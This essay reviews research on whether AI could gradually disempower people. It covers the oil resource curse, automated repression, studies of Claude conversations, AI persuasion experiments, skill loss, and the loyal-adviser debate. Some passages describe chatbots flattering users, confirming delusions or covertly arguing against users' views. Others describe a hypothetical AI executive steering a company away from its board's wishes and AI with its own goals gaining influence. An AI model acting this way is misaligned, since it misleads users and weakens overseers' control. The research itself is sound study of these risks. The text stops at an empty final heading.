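Political scientists have argued for 25 years about whether oil income makes governments less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He related each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, to its oil exports as a share of its economy five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and its previous score. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Food and other farm exports had no such effect. This fits the hypothesis that states serve their citizens less when they need them less, since farming employs far more people than oil production.

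Ross also found that states were more democratic when they raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales. But allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, so taxation explains at most a small part of that effect. His measure also combines taxes on people with taxes on companies, so we can't use it to predict how a state funded by taxes on AI companies would behave. He quotes a sceptic, John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, though they had led to revolts.

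Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. In a footnote, Ross reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that kind of comparison in 2011 with data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed data from Ross's critics and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and rulers began to receive the money. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the rate was more than twice as high in countries without it. Ross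 was defending his own earlier finding, but the analysis used his critics' statistical model, and the result holds when each country is compared with its own past.

This suggests that a resource does the most political harm when the state controls the income from it. That complicates proposals to tax AI companies and share out the money, because the tax could protect people's incomes but also free the government from needing its citizens.

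If oil money keeps autocrats in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in those decades anyway, but after 15 years these had gained about 9 points on a 100-point scale relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. The countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

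The pattern has exceptions. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found an overall negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably between regions and political systems. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic, on average, than their neighbours. One explanation is that oil money stabilises whatever regime a country already has, a view that Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, attribute to several researchers. If AI income worked the same way, it would strengthen both established democracies and dictatorships.

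### Norway and the Gulf

Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for more than 60 years when it found oil. It put the oil money into a fund now worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the resource curse. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway.

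But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens' work. Oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, and a general strike would be a disaster. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but not that it would survive one that also made its citizens' work unnecessary.

Oil income has led to very different results in different dictatorships. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Irwin and colleagues wrongly state that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. The error matters because these cases are the hardest to explain under the hypothesis.

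The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers with oil money pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits.

On this account, a selfish ruler provides a service if it costs less than the expected loss from revolt that it prevents. Suppose the ruler has an income of 100, would lose all of it in a revolt, and can cut the yearly risk of one from 12% to 2% by spending 5 on health care. The spending is worthwhile because it saves 10 on average. If automated police cut the risk to 1% even without health care, the spending could save at most 1, and the ruler would stop. But if AI also made the ruler ten times richer and health care still cost 5, eliminating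 the remaining 1% risk would save 10, and the ruler would pay for health care again. Growth can therefore lead even selfish rulers to provide services, though it gives them no reason to share decisions. Drago and Laine add that such a ruler could always return to repression.

The Gulf also shows that being needed doesn't guarantee rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, only about a tenth of residents are citizens, and migrants do most of the work. The economy would stop without the migrants, but they have far fewer rights than the citizens. Each worker is easy to replace and deport, so they can't use the economy's dependence on them to bargain. The citizens live comfortably but can't remove their rulers, which makes them a fairly good example of relative disempowerment.

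### Soldiers, schools and the vote

Earlier history gives the hypothesis some of its best support. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built modern states to fight wars. They needed money and men from subjects who resisted, and the resulting bargains produced parliaments and rights. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918 after conscripting millions, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 during the Vietnam War.

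Duvenaud argues in his interview with Wiblin that democracy spread because countries with educated citizens who could vote built better armies and richer economies than their rivals. Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, similarly conclude from a model that the most capable states are those in constant competition with their own citizens, rather than despotic ones. If AI supplied that capability, despotism might no longer make a state less capable.

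But the timing often doesn't fit. Prussia introduced conscription in 1814 and kept a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918. Around 1900, the states of the American South took the vote from Black men whose labour their farms depended on. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 to under 1,500 within eight years. Rights have also remained after the need declined. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and Germany suspended it in 2011, and neither took the vote from the young men it no longer called up. Both countries still needed these men's work and taxes, so these cases test only part of the hypothesis.

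Schools don't fit the simple version either. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan examined 200 years of enrolment records and found that most countries had expanded primary schooling well before they became democracies. Rulers often did so after riots or civil wars because they wanted schools to teach obedience. If she is right, a state with no use for workers might still run schools, but that would be poor evidence that it was serving the pupils. It might also close the schools if surveillance kept order more cheaply.

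Researchers also disagree about why elites extended the vote. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites did so to prevent revolution, since a vote is harder to take back than a handout. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found support for this in England, where constituencies close to the Swing Riots elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued instead that part of the elite wanted a larger electorate, because politicians who had to please more people would build sewers and waterworks rather than hand out favours. Adam Przeworski's history of the suffrage suggests that poor men mostly won the vote by threatening revolt, whereas women often gained it because parties hoped for their support.

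Automated police would weaken the threat of revolution, but parties would still compete for votes even if no voter had a job. That competition is the best reason to doubt that established democracies would quickly abandon their citizens. But it lasts only while losing parties agree to leave office, and they have done so partly because they feared that soldiers, officials and workers would refuse to obey them if they stayed.

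### People whom states don't need now

States already support many people who produce little. Rich countries spend an average of about 8% of national income on public pensions and also care for people with severe disabilities who will never work.

States may support people who don't work, such as pensioners and children, out of real concern or because these groups and their relatives have influence. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and children will one day pay taxes. Votes can't be the whole explanation, because Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in 2004 that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies with similar incomes and populations. But workers everywhere expect to grow old, so a pension is partly a delayed wage. When Otto von Bismarck introduced German pensions in 1889, he hoped to draw workers away from socialism. A government that no longer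 cared what workers thought would lose that motive.

A better test of whether states care about people is how they treat those with no votes, jobs or influential relatives. Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu left disabled orphans in institutions where many died of hunger and cold. Democracies do help some people who can do nothing for them. Rich countries gave about 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, and although some of it bought influence, much of it paid for vaccines and food. They spend about 24 times as much on pensions, which are harder to cut. The United States closed its main aid agency in July 2025, while politicians in both parties were promising to protect pensions.

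In a much richer world, a government that cared only a little about its citizens could still support them all. Pensioners are roughly a fifth of the population in rich countries, so paying everyone today's average pension would cost about five times what pensions cost now, or about 40% of today's national income. A government that spent only 0.33% of national income on this could afford it once the economy had grown about 120-fold, which would take 29 years at the 18% annual growth in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios. People would need other support until then, and the payments would be charity that the government could withdraw.

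No state has ever supported a whole population that it didn't need. Every existing welfare system has operated alongside workers, soldiers and officials who could cause trouble if the government abandoned their parents or children. The evidence from pensions is therefore an encouraging sign of people's motives, but it is little help in predicting what a government would do if that pressure disappeared.

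### Did kings lose power peacefully?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects the people who formally control the state to keep their influence even if ordinary citizens lose theirs. Kulveit and Duvenaud doubt this, and both point to kings who became figureheads.

Charles I was executed and James II was driven from the throne, which seems to weaken the comparison. Kings gave way to violence and the threat of it. An AI that did what its owners wanted would threaten nobody, so ministers would have no similar reason to give way.

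But monarchs lost much of their remaining power without a fight, because earlier violence had made the Crown dependent on Parliament. After 1689 the Crown could not lawfully keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and it increasingly relied on Parliament for money. No monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. In 1834 William IV dismissed a government he disliked, but his preferred ministers couldn't win votes in the House of Commons, and he had to take the old ones back within months.

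Ministers could become dependent on AI without any violence, because it worked well. The analogy with the king and the Commons fails instead because the Commons wanted power and used the king's dependence to get it, whereas an obedient AI would make no demands of the minister. But the company that supplied the AI might make demands, and officials could quietly lose power to that company.

### Who would refuse the order?

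On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police and soldiers were waiting, but they didn't shoot, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments or occupiers from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They think one reason is that soldiers and police are more willing to change sides when nobody is attacking them.

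Machines wouldn't hesitate in this way unless someone designed them to. They would also reduce the number of people a government had to trust. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informers. With AI, a small fraction of those people could monitor far more conversations.

Even partial automation would make public refusal much less likely. Suppose each person who must help carry out an order has a 1% chance of publicly refusing, whatever the others do. If the order needs 1,000 people, somebody will almost certainly refuse. If automation cuts that number to 20, there is an 82% chance that nobody will. The real difference may be greater, since one refusal often encourages others.

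Engineers could build military and police AI to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. A conscript's conscience is less predictable, but the government can't edit it the way it might edit an AI's instructions. The AI's refusals would protect citizens only if the government couldn't change those instructions or rewrite the law first.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. This measure is useful, but it isn't a reliable warning on its own. In 2023 Ireland's government got more than a quarter of its tax revenue from company profits, with about half of that coming from ten companies. Yet Ireland remains a healthy democracy, and its economy still needs Irish workers.

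A government that grew richer from AI while replacing its police with machines and restricting protest would be much more worrying. Another warning sign would be a strike or mass demonstration that a government could ignore, when a similar one ten years earlier had forced it to negotiate. Cuts to pensions or health care might come much later, because a rich government could keep paying for both for years after citizens lost the power to demand it.

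## Whether people are already handing over judgement and values

Keeping the right to vote would do citizens little good if they let AI decide what they wanted. Researchers can already look for signs of this, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

### What Claude's users hand over

*Who's in Charge?*, which appeared in January 2026, was the first large study of the question. Two of its authors, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, worked at Anthropic and had access to conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, are among Kulveit's co-authors, so a sceptic could suspect bias in either direction. The results cover only Anthropic's users, and other chatbots may attract different people and answer them differently.

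The researchers call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell her that the land is only scrub. It might lead her, without her noticing, to rank jobs above wildlife when she doesn't believe that. Or she might send the council a comment that the chatbot wrote for her and that misstates her view.

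This definition covers how people judge and act within their circumstances, but not how much those circumstances allow them to do. A prisoner who sees his situation clearly and lives by his own values is empowered in this sense. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need it to judge or act well. The researchers don't consider people disempowered if they forget how to steer by the stars once satellite navigation exists.

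A transcript rarely reveals a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly disempower someone. They sampled 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion, for example, counted as severe. In a test, the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time. That standard is lenient, since always answering "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

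| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations | Number in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

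A popular chatbot may have 100 million conversations a day, so rare problems can affect many people. These problems are more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then later told it "it wasn't me". Others cut off relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had said were true, and most users who adopted such beliefs kept them.

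The researchers found no case in the December sample of a user whose values had actually been distorted. But their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the change and complained about it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really shifted would see nothing to complain about, so the study could hardly detect the harm that matters most to the argument about culture.

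Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also liked conversations in which they had adopted a false belief. They were less happy with those in which they had acted against their values, though the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret.

A company that trained its AI on such ratings might unintentionally teach it to disempower people. To test this, the researchers generated 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers and had a preference model, which scores answers during training, choose from up to 32 answers to each. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average answer. So this part of Anthropic's training didn't seem to make the problem much worse, but didn't correct it either.

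In more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects. The researchers don't know why, and the increase might come partly from who gives feedback. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ratings concern disempowering conversations and 500 are complaints about plain errors. If a better model halves the error complaints, the share of ratings that concern disempowering conversations rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though there are still only 50 of them.

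The paper warns that workers who adopt an assistant's values could outcompete the rest, and that small distortions can accumulate as people end up in situations they chose with distorted judgement. But it accepts that the process Kulveit describes could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. People might judge well and still lose their influence because nobody needed their work.

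### One open argument and eight quiet weeks

Most of those Claude users asked for the guidance they got, but a chatbot could also try to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with chatbots that argued for an assigned side. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a written message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

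*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers for the charity Save the Children. The AI was more persuasive, but little of the effect lasted. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained, at least as large a share as for the humans. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

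People in these experiments had agreed to discuss whatever the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The others had a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

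The eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the policy, the eight weeks would have shifted about 1 vote in every hundred, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the conversation would have shifted about 21.

After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then put an economics story in every user's news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. This lack of exposure explains only part of why the quiet arguments had less effect than the open conversation. Passing remarks also seem to persuade much less than a sustained argument. If the quiet arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, they moved the others by 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which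 is less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as fast as the British ones, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, or four times the effect of the quiet campaign.

This is reassuring about the risk that an AI company could secretly swing an election, but less so about gradual disempowerment, which needs no secret campaign. People who ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner have chosen the subject and want an answer, so their situation is closer to the open conversation, and they may well act on what they hear. In a British trial with 2,302 participants, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later reported following its advice, though it brought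 no lasting improvement in their well-being.

### Better stories that resemble each other

AI could also influence a culture by giving millions of people similar suggestions, even if it doesn't push the culture in any particular direction. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Readers rated the stories as more creative when the writers could get ideas from AI, and the weaker writers gained most, so each writer had a reason to use it. But the stories by writers who had access to AI were also more alike.

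Padmakumar and He (2024) found that argumentative essays also became more alike when people wrote them with a model tuned on human feedback, but not when they used its untuned predecessor. The added similarity came from the sentences the model supplied, while the sentences people wrote themselves remained as varied as before. This suggests that the writers' own thinking hadn't converged, at least within one sitting.

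The suggestions may also favour one culture over another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave writing tasks to 118 people in India and the United States, and found that AI suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles. Suggestions can also affect opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An AI assistant that favoured one side influenced both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

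In all these experiments, the participants who had help used the same few models for a short time. The effect might be weaker in daily life, where people use different models, give them different instructions and can ask for something unusual. It might also be stronger, because people use models for years.

### Skills that fade

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors became worse at colonoscopy, an inspection of the bowel with a camera, after working with AI that highlights suspicious growths. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using the AI for some patients, and looked only at colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

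This is a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes it as a 6% drop. The study had no comparison group of centres that hadn't adopted AI, so busier schedules or differences between the patients might explain part of the change.

A randomised experiment provides stronger evidence, though it concerns learning a skill rather than keeping one. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly, but scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely avoided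 the drop in exam scores.

Overreliance can also begin before anyone loses a skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting took more effort, or when they thought well of AI. The report also cites a survey of 666 people in which heavy users of AI tools described themselves as thinking less critically, but the survey doesn't show whether the heavy use or the less critical thinking came first.

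If the AI is always available and works well, patients may lose nothing when doctors get worse at working without it. But doctors are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, and they need the skill they are losing to do that. A hospital could keep a doctor in charge of every examination while that doctor became less able to disagree with the AI.

### Do models leave room for judgement?

An AI assistant can answer correctly and still discourage users from thinking for themselves. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether AI models ask clarifying questions, correct misinformation, encourage learning, keep suitable social boundaries, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating the user's values. For example, if a user asked a model to decide whether they should quit their job, it would score better by helping them decide than by deciding for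 them.

The models gave low to moderate support for users' agency, and newer or more capable ones weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models did best overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation. So a company can improve on one aspect of agency while doing badly on another, and a single score would hide this.

AI wrote the users' messages and graded the answers, so the benchmark measures how models treat simulated users, as judged by another model. It also doesn't account for when deference is sensible. A tired parent who asks for a dinner plan, for example, may not want a cooking lesson. *Who's in Charge?* similarly leaves open whether people's approval of disempowering conversations is a mistake they would regret or a sign that they want to leave some decisions to someone else.

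The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI can affect people's skills, beliefs and decisions, but that the effects depend on who uses it and how. Some studies link heavy use of AI companions to loneliness, while others find that companions relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect. The report attributes much of the uncertainty to a shortage of long-term studies, companies' control of the data, and the lack of an agreed definition of autonomy.

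### Who forms the audience?

Kulveit and colleagues expect that as AI produces more of what people read and watch, it will shape what they want, and therefore how they shop and vote.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that culture is the most dangerous place to lose influence, because people notice when they lose a job but feel no loss when their tastes change. On this account, AI can displace people by making culture, by selecting what they see, and by becoming the partner they talk through their beliefs with. Sahoo offers little evidence that people have already lost control in these ways. The claim is also hard to disprove, because people who had lost control would report being as content as those who had not.

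Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people with money will still control the demand for culture. Kulveit replies under the post that economists usually take consumers' wishes as given, but culture largely creates them. He writes that, to some extent, "culture is what the consumers are made of". For example, he thinks anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan have influenced Elon Musk's opinions, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them.

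Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and so will still control what shapes their wishes. He adds that ideas which badly damaged someone like Musk would also reduce that person's influence. A reply on Kulveit's behalf points out that the owners might be shareholders in a company that makes money from clickbait. This seems right, because the people who control culture through ownership needn't be the people who consume it, just as a newspaper's owner, rather than its readers, has power over what it prints.

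Another commenter suggests that money may matter less than either side assumes. Suppose groups defending human interests pay for 1% of all AI-written material, and groups favouring AI pay for 99%. If a modest budget is enough to make an article or film about as engaging as it can be, the 1% could hold people's attention as well as the 99%. Audiences would then choose whichever message they preferred, which helps the human side only while they still prefer its message.

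Some evidence suggests that audiences don't simply consume whatever is most plentiful. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language web articles and reported in October 2025 that AI was producing about half of new articles by late 2024. But people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google's search results. Detectors make mistakes, and an algorithm determines Google's rankings, but AI's share of what people read was evidently far below its share of what was published.

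The experiment by Velez and colleagues also supports Davidson, because users mostly decided what to talk about and the chatbot had trouble changing the subject. The ratings of Claude's conversations support Kulveit, because users got what they asked for and liked it, even when it led them to believe something false. Demand can protect people from material they dislike, but much less from flattery.

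### From single users to a civilisation

These findings fall far short of showing that humanity is losing its influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers whether individual losses of autonomy could build up across economies and political systems until they affected whole societies. It calls this possibility "highly speculative" and says that researchers have no methods for measuring it.

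Adding up the effects on individuals could be misleading. If each of a town's 1,000 voters has a 60% chance of picking the better of two plans, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will almost certainly be right because the mistakes largely cancel out. If everyone instead follows the same AI, which is right 90% of the time, a study of individuals would find that each voter's judgement had improved greatly. But the town would now choose wrongly one time in ten, because everyone would make the same mistake.

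Real voters read the same newspapers and listen to their friends, so their mistakes aren't independent, and an actual town would lose less and might gain. But the example shows why the evidence on sameness may matter more for civilisation than the rate of severe conversations. A slight push on everyone the same way might change a country's direction, which a few thousand deluded users are unlikely to do, though the harm to them and their families is serious.

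Better measurements would help connect evidence about individuals with evidence about institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that studies following a system over time might detect gradual disempowerment in armed forces before its worst effects. Studies that followed the same users for years could also show whether their values drifted and whether they noticed. Researchers could introduce an AI tool in some towns or companies before others, in random order, and compare how much people disagreed with one another and how often they changed a decision.

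Sahoo proposes a cultural index for each country, a weighted average of four scores: how much of popular culture people make, how much of the selection they do, how much they talk to one another rather than to AI, and how varied AI's output is. Citizens' assemblies would help set the weights. With equal weights, the index would fall by 10 points if the human-made share of culture fell from 90% to 50% and the other scores stayed the same. The index would be a useful warning of change, but it wouldn't measure influence very well. It would fall if AI made a film exactly as a viewer had asked, and rise if officials wrote propaganda by hand.

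Researchers could test more directly whether institutions still respond when people change their minds. If a council's residents came to want a library more than a bypass, researchers could check whether the budget changed, and compare the result with councils that used less AI. They could also record how often managers overruled an AI's advice and what happened when they did. A low rate might only mean that the advice was good, so some organisations could plant errors in the advice to see whether staff noticed.

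None of these measurements would show that a loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a low level of influence describes only the moment when it is assessed. Researchers could begin with small tests of recovery. If a hospital's doctors had become worse at finding growths, some of the doctors could work without AI for six months, with a colleague checking their results, to see whether the skill returned.

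## Whether AI advisers loyal to each person would prevent the loss

Today's chatbots can weaken people's judgement, but better ones might protect it. Some AI safety researchers argue that if people had capable AI that served them and told them the truth, they would learn of any coming loss of control in time to prevent it. Ryan Greenblatt made this case in early 2025, in an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and credited Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano with making it earlier. In 2021, Kosoy and Christiano had criticised a first version of Andrew Critch's "production web", a story about automated companies that end up needing no human customers.

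Put together, their argument goes like this:

1. Each person has a very capable AI that truthfully serves them.
2. If people are about to lose their influence, these AIs foresee it and say so when asked.
3. Hardly anyone wants to lose their influence, so people ask what they can do.
4. The AIs suggest remedies, and help people bargain with one another where a remedy needs cooperation.
5. So if people still lose their influence for good, some of the AIs can't have been serving them, and the underlying problem was alignment.

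Kosoy applied the last step to the production web and concluded that its management software wasn't aligned with the companies' owners. Christiano asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. Critch answered that the board would have told it not to. In his story, boards meet regularly to correct the AI's priorities, then drop the meetings because companies without them move faster. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to carry on, even though every board wishes the others would stop.

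Christiano considers an AI clearly misaligned if it keeps a board happy from day to day while taking the company in a direction the board would hate. But if "aligned" means that an AI prevents every loss its owner would regret, the fifth step is true by definition. That leaves open whether anyone would build such an AI or choose to use it.

Greenblatt's own conclusion is also narrow, since he expects only that some people will keep control. He worries about others using AI to grab power, and he told one critic that the typical person shouldn't find his view reassuring. He added that the argument wasn't airtight.

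### Copying the winning strategy

Loyal advisers would not help much if they always lost to ruthless rivals. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano sets out the idea that people can copy their rivals' methods of gathering resources. With loyal AI and similar resources, they could match even an AI with its own goals. They would aim for flexible influence, meaning resources they could later use for whatever they turned out to want. If they began with 99% of the world's resources, they could expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

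The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra piece never hurts its owner. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could place a piece anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

The real contest is less symmetrical than Hex. An AI could threaten to kill people, who might have no equivalent threat. People also want to spend resources on their lives now. If an AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on gaining influence, and people spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share of that spending is 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss, not one that grows until people have nothing.

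Commenting on the essay, Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes, and that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will lose to one that has no user to obey. Christiano replied that he was picturing a user who tells the AI to gain influence the user can direct later and lets it work out how, rather than one who gives narrow orders such as starting a car company. He conceded that some people might hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

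Greenblatt estimated how much caution might lower a company's chance of winning a race to build superintelligence. Two companies compete, the winner takes everything, and only one of them cares whether people stay in control. That careful company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If researchers have already solved alignment, its AI can do whatever the rival's does, and it wins almost half the time. If it must stop for a month to work on safety, it wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If that work has an even chance of success, the careful company gets a good outcome one time in six.

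That is three times worse than an even race, but the company stops only once. A critic in the same discussion expected the disadvantage to recur, because people would have to keep checking even a loyal AI while less careful competitors gained on them.

### Whose adviser is it?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz expects people to lose control even if developers learn to align AI "to a given user and developer". One reason, Kulveit argues, is that most AI will serve institutions. Kulveit thinks nobody seriously tries to build AI aligned with one individual. Even an obedient AI might answer to several people. *Maximum Entropy Morality, Metaplastic Constitutionalism and the Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes obedience to a person or institution as one possible goal for developers, perhaps with a chain of command and officials who can override the user.

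Kulveit imagines what an adviser under such control might tell a worried citizen. The adviser confirms that people are losing their influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then explains that it can't discuss how to destabilise the government, because overseers loyal to the government are watching it, and offers mental health advice instead.

Greenblatt replies, much as Davidson does, that the people who control institutions will ask whether a change would take away their power. Even without a personal representative, they could ask any AI that wasn't deliberately misleading them. Kulveit thinks leaders have less freedom than this implies. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers partly serve the organisations they lead, which reward them with money and status, and they sincerely believe in what they are doing.

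Greenblatt's reply is convincing for a founder who owns most of a company's shares, but it offers much less to someone without shares or a job. People might get more loyal advice by running their own assistants. Brookings' *Context maxxing* (2026) argues that open-source AI under the user's control could help people think and act for themselves better than the standard ChatGPT or Claude website does. But even a loyal adviser needs something to bargain with. One of Kulveit's co-authors compares people to monkeys who own a valuable forest next to a human city. Some humans sincerely represent the monkeys, but they earn less than humans who work only for themselves. Taxes and rents rise, and eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell.

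### Unwelcome advice

People may also prefer an adviser that tells them what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, and said it had given too much weight to their immediate reactions. The company was able to fix the problem, but it did so after a public outcry over flattery that users could easily recognise. An adviser that played down people's slow loss of influence would be harder to catch, and many customers might like it.

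Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that even a truthful adviser would make up for its user's lack of wisdom. His "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds that an AI that satisfies unwise preferences doesn't create wisdom out of nothing. Someone might care more about keeping a belief, or about not causing trouble, than about a danger ten years away. An AI that respected this preference would be serving them, even if they ended up miserable. So their misery wouldn't prove that the AI had been disloyal, although the fifth step assumes it would.

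Defenders of the argument can answer that people who listen to good advice will keep their resources. If only 1% listen, people's influence might fall a hundredfold, but it wouldn't disappear, and those who listened could help the others. But Byrnes points out that some problems need nearly everyone to act wisely. If half the world's AI developers let their advisers negotiate a halt to a dangerous race and the other half think this is stupid, the race continues. If half of a health agency's officials ask how to allow more testing in a pandemic and the rest ask how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment, the agency may still forbid the tests.

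Climate change is a partial test of whether warnings lead to action, since governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades and have done less than they warranted. But climate policy requires people to pay now for benefits that go largely to others. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks leaders warned of their own imminent destruction would act more as they have with nuclear weapons, which they have avoided using against one another. His comparison fits a fast, deadly threat better than one that leaves leaders comfortable for years.

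### What does the user want?

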